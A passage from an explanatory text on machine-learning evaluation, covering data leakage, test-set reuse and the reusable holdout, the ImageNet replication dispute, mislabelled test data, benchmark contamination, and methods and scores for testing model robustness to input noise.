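| Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.69 | 0.54 |

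The leak changed the models' ranking as well as their scores, because a random forest can pick out the narrow range of values that the imputation produced for peaceful years and logistic regression can't. The corrected figures are still unreliable, as Kapoor and Narayanan warn, because 95% of the test set's values are missing.

Another of the four studies included variables such as the estimated duration of the war, which has a value only if a war broke out. Its best model was 99.0% accurate as published. After correction, the best model was 97.5% accurate, no better than predicting that each country's situation would not change from the year before.

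According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. They propose that researchers fill in a form with 21 questions about how they separated the data, why each input is legitimate and whether the test set represents the cases the claim is about. The answers can still be false, and only people with the code and data can check them. In 2024, a group of 19 researchers led by Kapoor and Narayanan published broader guidelines with 32 recommended practices (Lyon, 2024).

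### Choosing among many models

A test set can be separate from the training set and still mislead if developers use it to choose a model. Suppose 100 models all have a true error of 5%. If their measured errors vary independently, the lowest will be about 2.7% on 500 test examples and about 4.5% on 10,000. The chosen model's measured error is therefore too low, especially on the smaller test set, even though the model is no better than the others.

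The bias grows slowly with the number of models if the developers fix all of them before seeing any scores. A test set of 10,000 examples can estimate the errors of a million such models simultaneously to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, by the formula for finite classes in the previous section. That margin is only about twice the margin for one model. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) finds little cause for concern in this case because most test sets in machine learning have at least 10,000 examples.

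The guarantee fails when developers use earlier test scores to design later models. This is called adaptive overfitting. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess the 10,000 yes-or-no labels of a test set at random. The best of them will be right on about 51.6% of the test set. Somebody who sees all the scores, but none of the labels, can reverse the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote will be right on about 60% of the test set but still only 50% of new examples.

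*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, describes the ideal remedy as setting the test set aside and using it only once, at the end. Few people manage this over years of work on a shared benchmark. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, suggests keeping several test sets and turning each into a validation set after a round of use. If the old and fresh sets come from the same source, the difference between a model's errors on them measures how much reuse has biased the old set's error.

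### The reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to use one held-out set many times. The analyst has full access to the training set but can use the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model, the algorithm compares the training error with the held-out error. If they differ by less than a threshold plus random noise, it returns the training error, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out error with noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning results.

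With a threshold of 4 points, for example, if a model has a training error of 5% and a held-out error of 6%, the reported error is 5%. If the errors are 2% and 11%, the reported error is near 11%, and the analyst knows that the model has overfitted.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a limit on how much any single example can affect the answers. If n is the number of held-out examples, B the budget and s the size of the noise, then replacing one held-out example changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most

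exp(2B/(sn)).

With 10,000 examples, a budget of 10 and noise of 0.01, the factor is about 1.22. Since no single example matters much, the analyst cannot tune a model to the peculiarities of the held-out set. The analyst can still notice that a model has badly overfitted when the noise is one percentage point, but that much noise can hide the difference between two good models.

### How much damage reuse does in practice

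The website Kaggle hosts prediction contests that come close to a natural experiment. Competitors can submit many times and see their score on one part of the test data, the public leaderboard. The final ranking, the private leaderboard, uses another part that stays secret until the end. In a 2019 study, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores across about a hundred competitions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* summarizes the result as little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the public ranking was also a very good guide to the private one, which surprised its authors.

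This is stronger evidence than most, because both parts of the test data come from the same distribution. However, competitors know that a secret test will follow, so they have a reason not to overfit to the public score. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020), a review of six contests, found no substantial overfitting to the competitors' own validation sets either. It suggests that the leaderboard helped, since competitors could tell from a drop there that they were overfitting, but a researcher working alone gets no such warning.

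Reusing held-out data can be harmful. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies automated searches for the best settings of a learning algorithm. A search overtunes when it moves to a setting with a lower validation error but a higher test error than an earlier choice. About 40% of the searches showed at least some overtuning.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether almost ten years of heavy reuse had inflated the published scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, drawing from the original sources and following the original instructions for choosing and labelling images. The source for CIFAR-10 was a larger collection called Tiny Images, whose finer labels helped to limit differences between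 the old and new sets, according to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a first report on the project.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model went from 83% to 72%, a drop the researchers equate with about five years of progress.

There are three possible reasons for such a drop. Let S be the old test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new ones. Then

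error on S′ − error on S = [error on D − error on S] + [error on D′ − error on D] + [error on S′ − error on D′].

The first term is the effect of reuse, the second is the effect of a changed distribution, and the third is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about 1 point, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages to separate the effect of test-set reuse from that of a changed distribution. Later models had more opportunity to benefit from the old test set, so if reuse had caused the drop in accuracy, their gains over earlier models should have been smaller on the new one. The gains were larger. On CIFAR-10, the best later model beat an early neural network by 9.9 points on the old test set (98.4% against 88.5%) and by 18 points on the new one (95.5% against 77.5%). Across all the models, each point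 gained on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the rankings hardly changed.

The size of the extra gain depends on whether errors are compared in percentage points or as ratios. As a ratio, the later CIFAR-10 model lost more, because its error nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the early network's error doubled. But the rankings are the same on either scale, and 18 points of progress on images that no developer had seen can't come from fitting the old test set. Developers who used the old scores to pick a model mostly picked the right one. The scores were unreliable only for predicting how accurate that model would be on a slightly different set of images.

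Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if reusing the test set had lowered every model's error by about the same amount, they would have seen the same rankings and gains. Ruling this out would take a new test set from exactly the old distribution, and nobody had kept one.

They offer two reasons why reuse may have done so little harm. One is that researchers mostly act on improvements, which limits how much they learn from the test set. The other is that the models resemble each other. In the example of 100 models with a true error of 5%, a correlation of 0.75 between their measured errors would halve the winner's advantage, because the models would share most of their luck.

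### The dispute over how the new images were selected

If the distribution changed, what changed in it? The original ImageNet team had shown candidate images to paid online workers and asked which ones contained a given object. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency, and images with a high frequency tend to be easy. Recht and colleagues asked at least ten workers about each candidate and matched the frequencies of the new images to those of the old ones. They also built two easier sets from the same candidates:

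| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A change in the selection rule therefore moved the average accuracy by 14 points, with correct labels throughout.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the matching itself went wrong. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of an image's true frequency. The old images had already passed a quality filter, while the new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with many poor ones. When a new candidate and an old image both score 75%, the candidate's score is more likely to be too high by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged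 ones that always land heads. A few of the fair coins will land heads ten times in a row and so look the same as the rigged ones.

In a simple model of the process, the new set is a mixture of images like the old ones and images like the unfiltered pool. With one illustrative choice of parameters, ten workers per image leave 4/14, or 29%, of the new set looking like the pool. More workers reduce this share, but no finite number removes it.

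They then asked 40 workers about each image. The average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the original measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. After they corrected for the difference, 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. In the original data, using five workers instead of ten to choose the images increased the drop from 12 points to 14, as their account predicts.

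This result supports Recht and colleagues on the main question, because it attributes most of the drop to a changed distribution rather than test-set reuse. It undermines their more worrying conclusion, that models fail even on a faithful copy of their test set, because the copy was less faithful than they thought. The remaining 3.6 points could come from reuse or from some other difference between the two sets of images.

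Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, propose another difference. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, but the scoring accepts only one label. When they allowed for this in a test of 315 models, the drop became much smaller. They cite an earlier estimate that 30.0% of images in the old set and 34.4% in the new one have several valid labels. That 4.4-point difference can't by itself produce a drop of more than 11 points, so these images would also have to be harder in the new set.

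### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong test labels can make a good model look bad. If a two-class model has a true error of 2%, and 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, its measured error will be about 6.8%. A review of ImageNet cited by Anzaku and colleagues found that nearly half of the best models' apparent errors were correct labels that the test set did not accept.

Wrong test labels can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test labels are wrong because the annotators confuse two kinds of bird. Model A makes 20 mistakes, all on correctly labelled images, so its true error is 2%. The scoring also marks it wrong on all 50 mislabelled images, which raises its measured error to 7%. Model B makes 30 mistakes on correctly labelled images and repeats the annotators' confusion on 30 of the mislabelled ones. Its true error is 6%, but its measured error is only 5%,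 so it appears better than model A. The train-test gap cannot reveal this, because the same annotators usually label the training data and make the same mistakes there.

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, then asked people to check them, and found errors in all ten. They also showed that when enough test labels are wrong, correcting them can put a smaller network ahead of a larger one.

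To find wrong labels, developers can ask new annotators to check the examples that a model gets wrong, and should include a random sample of those it gets right. Otherwise they will correct only the wrong labels that raise the measured error and miss those the model has learned to reproduce.

### Training on the test material

Developers of language models collect training text from the web, where many test questions and their answers are public. A model may therefore have been trained on the test questions, which is called benchmark contamination. If a model can solve 60% of new questions and has memorized the answers to a random 20% of the test, it will score 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 68%. The developer may not know about the overlap, because nobody has read all the training text.

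Searching the training data for the test questions finds exact copies but can miss translations and paraphrases. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but they can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare a model's scores on the old and new sets, much as Recht and colleagues did with images. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems, and called the new set GSM1k. Several model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to show larger drops, which suggests that memorization contributed to the drops, not just harder questions.

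Without such further evidence, a drop on new questions is ambiguous, because a copy of a test can easily be harder than the original, as the dispute over ImageNet shows. The most reliable remedy is to write the test after the model's training data were collected and keep it private. Even a private test becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting their models to improve their scores on it.

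## How do you measure whether a model is stable under added noise?

Testing a trained model by noise injection takes six steps:

1. Fix the model. Its parameters stay as they were after training, and random components such as dropout are off, so any change in a prediction comes from the noise.
2. Run the model on held-out examples without noise, and record its predictions and its error.
3. Choose a type of noise and a noise level σ.
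4. Add a new random draw of the noise to each example, run the model again, and repeat this many times.
5. Combine the results into a score, such as the average error or the flip rate.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at other noise levels and plot the noise-error curve, which shows the held-out error at each σ.

*Robustness*, a documentation page for the model-testing toolbox PiML, describes a version of the test with ten repetitions at each noise level. The test assumes that the correct answers stay the same when the inputs change. This is reasonable if the noise represents measurement error, because a house sells for the same price even if someone has measured its floor area wrongly. But if the noise represents real differences between houses, a larger house should get a higher predicted price, and the test would count that increase as an error.

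The examples need to be held out because training error is too low to use as a baseline. An interpolating model's training error is essentially zero, so even tiny changes in its predictions would multiply that error enormously.

### A linear model

Suppose a model predicts f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, and a tester adds independent noise with σ = 0.1 to both inputs. The noise changes each prediction by 3ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two random draws. This change is zero on average, and its variance is

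0.1² × (3² + 0.5²) = 0.01 × 9.25 = 0.0925.

The noise is unrelated to the errors the model already makes, so the expected squared error rises by exactly 0.0925, whatever it was before. Nearly all of the rise (0.09) comes from the first input. Doubling σ to 0.2 would quadruple the rise to 0.37.

Whether an increase of 0.0925 is large depends on the clean error, meaning the error without noise. If the clean error is 0.05, the noise almost triples the error. If another model with the same weights has a clean error of 2, perhaps because its constant term is wrong, the same noise raises its error by less than 5%. The second model would get a better stability score based on ratios, although the first is far more accurate at every noise level.

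The rise also doesn't show that the weights are wrong. If the true weights are 3 and 0.5, the correct model has the same rise of 0.0925. A model with smaller weights would be more stable but would predict worse on clean data.

### What the test measures in other models

For a smooth nonlinear model, the effect of small noise depends mainly on the gradient, which is the set of slopes of the prediction with respect to each input. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived the relation for noise added during training, but the same expansion applies to a finished model. If the noise is independent across inputs and has standard deviation σ, the expected squared error at an input x with true answer y is approximately

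(f(x) − y)² + σ² × [sum of squared slopes + (f(x) − y) × sum of second derivatives].

In Bishop's printed formula, the term with the second derivatives has an extra factor of ½, which should not be there.

The sum of squared slopes is never negative, so this term can't lower the error, but the other term can. For example, the model f(x) = x² predicts 0 at x = 0. If the true answer there is 1, the prediction is too low, and any noise raises it. With σ = 0.1, the expected squared error falls from 1 to about 0.98.

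Such effects largely cancel if the model's predictions are right on average at each input, because positive and negative errors f(x) − y then offset each other. Bishop uses this argument to drop the second term for a well-trained network. The remaining term is σ² times the average sum of squared slopes. For the linear model, the slopes are the weights, and their squares add up to 9.25, as before. Testing a good smooth model with small noise therefore roughly measures how steep the model is around the held-out examples.

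The expansion does not work for decision trees. Their predictions are flat between jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and the formula gives no change under noise. Most small perturbations do leave the prediction unchanged, but a few move an example across a jump. The mean squared change therefore grows in proportion to σ, not σ², as long as the noise is small compared with the distance between jumps.

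Whether noise changes a classifier's answer depends on how far the example is from the boundary between classes, relative to the size of the noise. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when a score with the same weights, 3 and 0.5, is positive. Noise with σ = 0.1 changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of √0.0925, or about 0.30. An example with a score of 0.5 then has about a 5% chance of changing class, which rises to about 21% at σ = 0.2. Scher and Trügler derive exact solutions of this kind for a linear classifier and a simple rule-based one. For most other models, testers have to estimate the probability by sampling noise.

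### Choosing the noise for tabular data

Adding the same amount of noise to every column of a table rarely makes sense, because the columns have different units. An error of 0.1 is large for a height in metres and negligible for an income in dollars. Prakash and colleagues therefore set the standard deviation of the noise to a fixed fraction of each feature's standard deviation, and call this fraction the budget. With a budget of 2%, 99.7% of perturbations are smaller than 6% of the feature's standard deviation.

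This choice affects which features matter. In the linear model, suppose x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ has one of 10. With a budget of 10%, x₁ gets noise of 0.1 and x₂ gets noise of 1. The expected squared error now rises by 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, mostly because of the input with the smaller weight.

Scaling by the standard deviation makes the noise comparable across features but does not make it realistic. A laboratory may measure one quantity to within 1% of its spread and another to within 30%. Describing the uncertainty accurately takes expert knowledge of each application, as Scher and Trügler point out. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of language models that act as judges. It scales its noise to the variance of each feature and treats a pass as valid only for the family of noise tested.

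The tester must also decide whether to correlate the noise in different features. Prakash and colleagues draw noise with the same correlations as the data, so that the perturbed examples stay plausible. If unemployment tends to fall when inflation rises, the perturbations should usually move the two in opposite directions. In the linear model, a correlation of 0.9 between the two noise terms would increase the rise in expected squared error from 0.0925 to 0.1195, and a correlation of −0.9 would reduce it to 0.0655. Correlated noise is a good choice for simulating differences between real cases. For measurement error, independent noise is often better, because two instruments can have unrelated errors even when the quantities they measure are related.

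Prakash and colleagues also offer an adaptive version that adds less noise where the data are dense. They divide each feature into bins by rank, measure the spread within each bin and scale the noise to match that spread. A $1,000 change in a bill is large when most similar customers have bills within $200 of each other, but small when their bills differ by tens of thousands of dollars.

PiML handles skewed features by adding noise to an example's rank instead of its value. In its illustration, a feature has the values 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. Noise raises the rank of a 3 from 0.7 to 0.82, which the method rounds to 0.8, the rank of a 40. The new value is always one that occurs in the data, but a small change in rank can produce a large change in value.

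Features that take only whole numbers, such as a customer's number of children, need rounding after the noise is added, and rounding can remove the noise entirely. If a count has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise budget is 5%, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. It would have to reach ten times that, or 0.5, to change a whole number. The model would appear perfectly stable to noise in this feature because the test never changed it. Prakash and colleagues increase the noise for discrete features until some values change.

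Testers usually leave categorical features alone because categories have no natural small changes. Changing the season from winter to summer without changing the temperature would produce an example that rarely occurs. PiML can perturb these features by resampling values at random, drawing each category in proportion to how common it is. With three categories that make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the data, resampling 30% of the values changes only about 20% of all values, because the new category is often the same as the old one.

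Prakash and colleagues propose treating two categories as close if their average outcomes are similar, and allowing only combinations of categories that occur in the training data. In their data on credit card customers in Taiwan, 23.5% of customers with a university education defaulted, compared with 25.6% of those with a high school education and 19.7% of those with a graduate degree. By this measure, university is closer to high school than to graduate school. But two groups can default equally often for different reasons, so changing one to the other may not be a small change in any other sense.

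For images, testers often express the noise on the pixel scale, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The same σ means something different if they scale the noise by each pixel's standard deviation. For example, a corner pixel that is black in every image would then get no noise. The length of the noise vector also grows with the number of inputs. It is about σ times the square root of that number, so σ = 0.1 gives a length of about 0.14 with two inputs and 2.8 with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

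### Four scores

The two simplest scores are the average error at a chosen σ and, for classifiers, the flip rate. Prakash and colleagues use a score for numerical predictions, including predicted probabilities, called the average root perturbed prediction volatility (ArPPV). For each example i, they perturb the inputs K times and calculate

√(average over the K draws of (noisy prediction − original prediction)²).

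ArPPV is the average of this quantity over all examples. In the linear model with σ = 0.1, it is √0.0925, or about 0.30. ArPPV has no upper limit, so Prakash and colleagues consider it more useful for comparing models than for judging a single one. They also suggest replacing the average over draws with the largest change, to measure bad cases. The largest change depends heavily on the number of draws. In the linear model, it is typically about 0.56 in 10 draws and 0.82 in 100.

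A fourth score gives a bound on the error. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, call a network θ-robust at significance α if θ is the smallest number for which

P(mean squared error on the noisy data ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

To estimate θ with α = 0.05, a tester could add noise to the whole dataset 1,000 times, calculate the mean squared error each time, and take the 950th smallest. A lower θ means the model is more robust.

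The bound applies to the average over the dataset, not to individual predictions, so it depends on the size of the dataset. If the linear model has no clean error and σ = 0.1, its expected error under noise is 0.0925 for any number of examples, but θ is about 0.134 with 31 examples and 0.099 with 1,000. The bound is higher with fewer examples because the averages vary more.

| Score | Compares the noisy prediction with | Value for a model that ignores its inputs |
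|---|---|---|
| Error at a given σ | the true answer | its clean error |
| Flip rate | the original prediction | 0 |
| ArPPV | the original prediction | 0 |
| θ | the true answer | its clean error |

The difference between the two kinds of comparison follows from a simple identity:

noisy prediction − truth = (noisy prediction − original prediction) + (original prediction − truth).

Flip rate and ArPPV measure only the change caused by noise. Error and θ also include the mistakes the model was already making. A score based on change needs no labels, but it can't replace a measure of accuracy. In *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019) define robustness as the probability that noise leaves a prediction unchanged. To keep the comparison fair, they consider only networks whose accuracy on clean images is close to or above that of an ordinary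 baseline.

Noise can't change a classifier's error by more than the flip rate, because only a prediction that changes can go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a two-class model has a clean error of 10% and a flip rate of 8%, its error under noise must be between 2% and 18%.

Besides the overall score, PiML can report a score for just the 30% of examples with the largest errors before noise is added. The model does much worse on these examples than on the full test set even without noise, because the toolbox selects them for their large errors. PiML's documentation emphasizes the gap under noise, but only the rise in error from the no-noise level gives new information.

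### How many draws are enough?

Suppose a tester adds noise to one example ten times and the prediction never changes. This is weak evidence that it rarely changes. If the true probability of a change is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of p that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Draws without a change | Highest compatible probability of a change |
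|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

If the prediction doesn't change in any of ten noisy draws, the usual approximate confidence interval has a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the prediction never changes. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) uses exact statistics and hypothesis tests instead, because approximations can miss rare failures and overestimate robustness.

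When changes do occur, the sampling error of the estimated probability is proportional to 1/√M, where M is the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) notes that this rate does not depend on the number of inputs, but finds that neural networks need many draws in practice. It derives formulas that approximate the probability without sampling.

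Estimating an average over a large dataset takes far fewer draws per example. Ten draws for each of 5,000 examples give 50,000 noisy predictions, which is plenty for estimating the overall flip rate. More draws per example would not remove the uncertainty that comes from the 5,000 examples themselves being a sample.

The number of examples that change in at least one draw is a poor measure of stability, because it tends to rise with the number of draws. An example with a 5% probability of changing in each draw will change at least once in 23% of tests with five draws and in 99% of tests with 100. *GOTabPFN* (2026), which presents a model for tables with very many columns, reports that 3.23% of samples (two of 62) changed class in at least one of five noisy copies. For any one of the other 60, five unchanged predictions are still compatible with a 45% probability of changing in each copy.

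A model can be stable under noise because its output doesn't depend on its inputs. The same tests checked for this by replacing all the inputs with zeros. Strong noise reduced accuracy only from 98.39% to 95.16%, but zeros reduced it to 64.52%, the share of the larger class, so the model was evidently using its inputs.

### Scoring images against a baseline

Random noise in each pixel is only one of the ways in which photographs go wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set called ImageNet-C with 15 corruptions:

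- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of each ImageNet validation image, made by applying 15 corruptions at five severities. Developers are supposed to test on these images without training on the same corruptions, and they can use four additional corruptions for tuning. This design makes it possible to see how a model's performance differs between corruptions, but whether success on one predicts success on another is a separate question.

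An average over all 75 versions would depend mostly on the hardest corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each model with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For each corruption c, they calculate

CE = (model's error summed over the five severities) / (AlexNet's error summed over the five severities).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage. A lower mCE is better. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7%.

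They also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before taking the ratio, to measure how much performance declines. ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. A network can do better than AlexNet on CE but worse on relative CE. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%. Suppose their average errors on some corruption are 80% and 62%. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on the corrupted images, so its CE is 62/80, or about 78%. But its error has risen by 38.1 points and AlexNet's by 36.5, so its relative CE is 104%.

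Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from such results that robustness barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that the improvement on corrupted images came mostly from better accuracy in general. That conclusion depends on measuring the rise in error in percentage points. AlexNet starts with a higher error, so its error can rise by at most 56.5 points before reaching 100%, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. For someone choosing between the two for use in fog, the relevant figure is the error in fog, which is lower for ResNet-50.

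Among the better networks, clean accuracy did not determine robustness to corruption. DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4%) and a much lower relative mCE (92.8%). Testing on corrupted images therefore gave developers information that the ordinary test set had not.

ImageNet-C scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, along with different AlexNet figures. The original ImageNet-C images also mix corruptions slightly, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them all as JPEGs, which adds some compression to the images with Gaussian noise.

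A companion test set, ImageNet-P, measures changes in predictions. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image gradually moves, tilts or becomes brighter. The score is the share of neighbouring frame pairs for which the model's prediction changes. Noisy frames have no natural order, so for noise the score compares each frame with the clean image. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this share the flip probability and use "flip rate" for its ratio to AlexNet's, although "flip rate" more commonly has a different meaning. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its prediction in 15.6% of neighbouring frame pairs as the image gradually changed size.

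Here too, accuracy can improve while stability worsens. Batch normalization, a standard way of rescaling signals inside a network, reduced the VGG-19 network's mCE from 88.9% to 81.6% but made its predictions less stable on ImageNet-P.

### Three models of credit card default

Prakash and colleagues tried their method on the data from Taiwan, which is used to predict which customers will fail to pay. They compared a generalized linear model, boosted decision trees and a neural network. They perturbed each test example 100 times, using noise that was correlated across numerical features, with a budget of 5%.

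| Model | Test AUC | Train-test gap in AUC | ArPPV, ordinary noise | ArPPV, adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.745 | 0.008 | 0.422 | 0.118 |
| Boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.035 | 0.521 | 0.159 |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.027 | 0.499 | 0.149 |

Prakash and colleagues do not state the scale of the ArPPV values, so only the comparisons between them are informative. In this test, the linear model was the most stable and the trees were the least. Making the noise independent lowered all the values (for example, from 0.422 to 0.378 for the linear model) but did not change the models' ranking. Customers' bills from different months are highly correlated in these data, and correlated noise pushes them all in the same direction, so its effects on the prediction add up.

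The order changed with the choice of features. When the researchers perturbed only sex, education and marital status, the trees were the most stable and the neural network the least. The network relied more on these features than the other two models did. It was also the least stable when they perturbed all features at once. A ranking by ArPPV therefore partly reflects how much each model relies on the features the tester chose to perturb.

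With small noise budgets, the trees were more volatile than the network, but the network's ArPPV rose faster as the budget increased. This is likely because a tree model's predictions change in jumps. The jumps make the model more volatile than the smooth function it approximates when the noise is smaller than the distance between them, but make little difference when the noise spans many jumps.

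Prakash and colleagues also looked for the customers whose predictions changed most. Large changes may mean that the model has fitted chance patterns, or that the risk of default really does change quickly with small changes in those customers' data. To tell these apart, they perturbed one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction moved steadily in one direction or went up and down. For the trees, the prediction went up and down as one of the bill amounts changed, which suggests overfitting. They recommend constraining the prediction to move in only one direction where that makes sense.

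They still preferred the trees, whose AUC fell more than the linear model's under added noise but remained the highest of the three. They sensibly based the choice on performance under noise and used the changes in predictions to help find where the best model needed repair.

### Five data sets and a misleading index

Levene and Harris applied their score to five small neural networks. Two are single-input regressors, one predicting US cancer death rates from the calendar year and the other predicting flu vaccination rates from an index number. The other three classify heart disease, breast cancer and MNIST digits. Their error is the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the true class and runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong).

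They increased σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, in units of each feature's standard deviation, and plotted θ divided by the clean error. A curve at height 2 means that the 95% bound on the noisy error is twice the clean error. They then fitted each curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used for growth:

height = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

Here d and a are the lower and upper limits, b controls how steeply the curve rises, and c is the noise level at which it rises fastest.

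Levene and Harris compare the five models using a robustness index. They first rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1, which removes a and d. For each pair of models, they find the share of the range from σ = 0 to σ = 1 in which one rescaled curve is below the other. A model's index is the average of these shares, and a higher index is supposed to mean a more robust model. The table shows their results with noise added to every numerical value. The heights at σ = 1 come from their fitted curves.

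| Data set | Clean error | σ at which the bound doubles | Height at σ = 1 | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 10.2 | 0.055 | 94 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 12.8 | 0.073 | 52 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.020 | 0.303 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | 0.106 | above 1 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| MNIST digits | 0.014 | 0.153 | 29 | 0.17 |

The cancer-deaths model ranks as the most robust of the five by the index but the least robust by the other two measures. Its bound doubles at σ = 0.055, while the heart-disease model's bound has not doubled even at σ = 1, where the noise is as large as the natural variation in the features.

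The rescaling causes this reversal. The fitted upper limit for the cancer-deaths model is 242 times its clean error. At σ = 1, the curve has reached 94, which is 39% of that limit, so the rescaled curve looks low. The heart-disease curve levels off at 2.2 and has covered 78% of its range by σ = 1, so its rescaled curve looks high. The index therefore gives a better score to a model whose error still has far to rise. The limit of 242 is also an extrapolation, since no noise level in the experiment produced an error close to it.

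The cancer-deaths result has other problems. Levene and Harris, who described both regressions as proofs of concept, had only 31 data points and tested the model on the same points they used to train it. The clean error is therefore a training error, so the ratios to it are probably too high. The noise is also hard to interpret because it is added to the date, which people who use such a model already know. The data cover the years 1990 to 2020, which have a standard deviation of about nine years, so σ = 0.055 is an error of about half a year.

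The height of the curve is a better guide than the index, but as a ratio it depends on the model's clean error. The heart-disease model starts with a Brier score of 0.106, so its curve cannot rise above about 9.4. Multiplying the heights by the clean errors gives bounds at σ = 1 of about 0.11 for breast cancer, 0.21 for heart disease and 0.40 for the digits. By this measure, the breast-cancer model is the best of the three classifiers under heavy noise, even though its error grew by a larger factor than the heart-disease model's.

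Guessing 50% for each class gives a Brier score of 0.25. Without noise, the heart-disease model's score is 0.144 lower, but the bound at σ = 1 leaves an advantage of only 0.045. The model may therefore have lost more than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, even though its error has not doubled. It also had an easier test, because 19 of its 28 inputs are categorical and received no noise.

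For regression, Levene and Harris recommend setting the largest acceptable noise level at the point where the bound doubles. For classifiers, they recommend the knee, where the curve bends most sharply before its steepest part. The knee can be misleading. For the digits it comes at σ = 0.19, when the bound is already 2.8 times the clean error, and for breast cancer it comes at σ = 0, which would mean that no noise is acceptable. A limit on the error itself, chosen for the application before the test, avoids both problems. The noise-error curve then shows how much noise the model can take before its error exceeds that limit.

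## If a model withstands random noise, what else will it withstand?

A noise-error curve shows how a model responds to the type of noise used in the test. People who run these tests usually also want to know how the model will perform under other types of noise, fog, blur, or deliberate attacks.

Most of the evidence comes from image networks that researchers trained on noisy images and then tested on something other than noise. Training on noise may change a network in other ways, so these results apply less directly to a network that does well in a noise test without such training.

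### One noise does not stand for another

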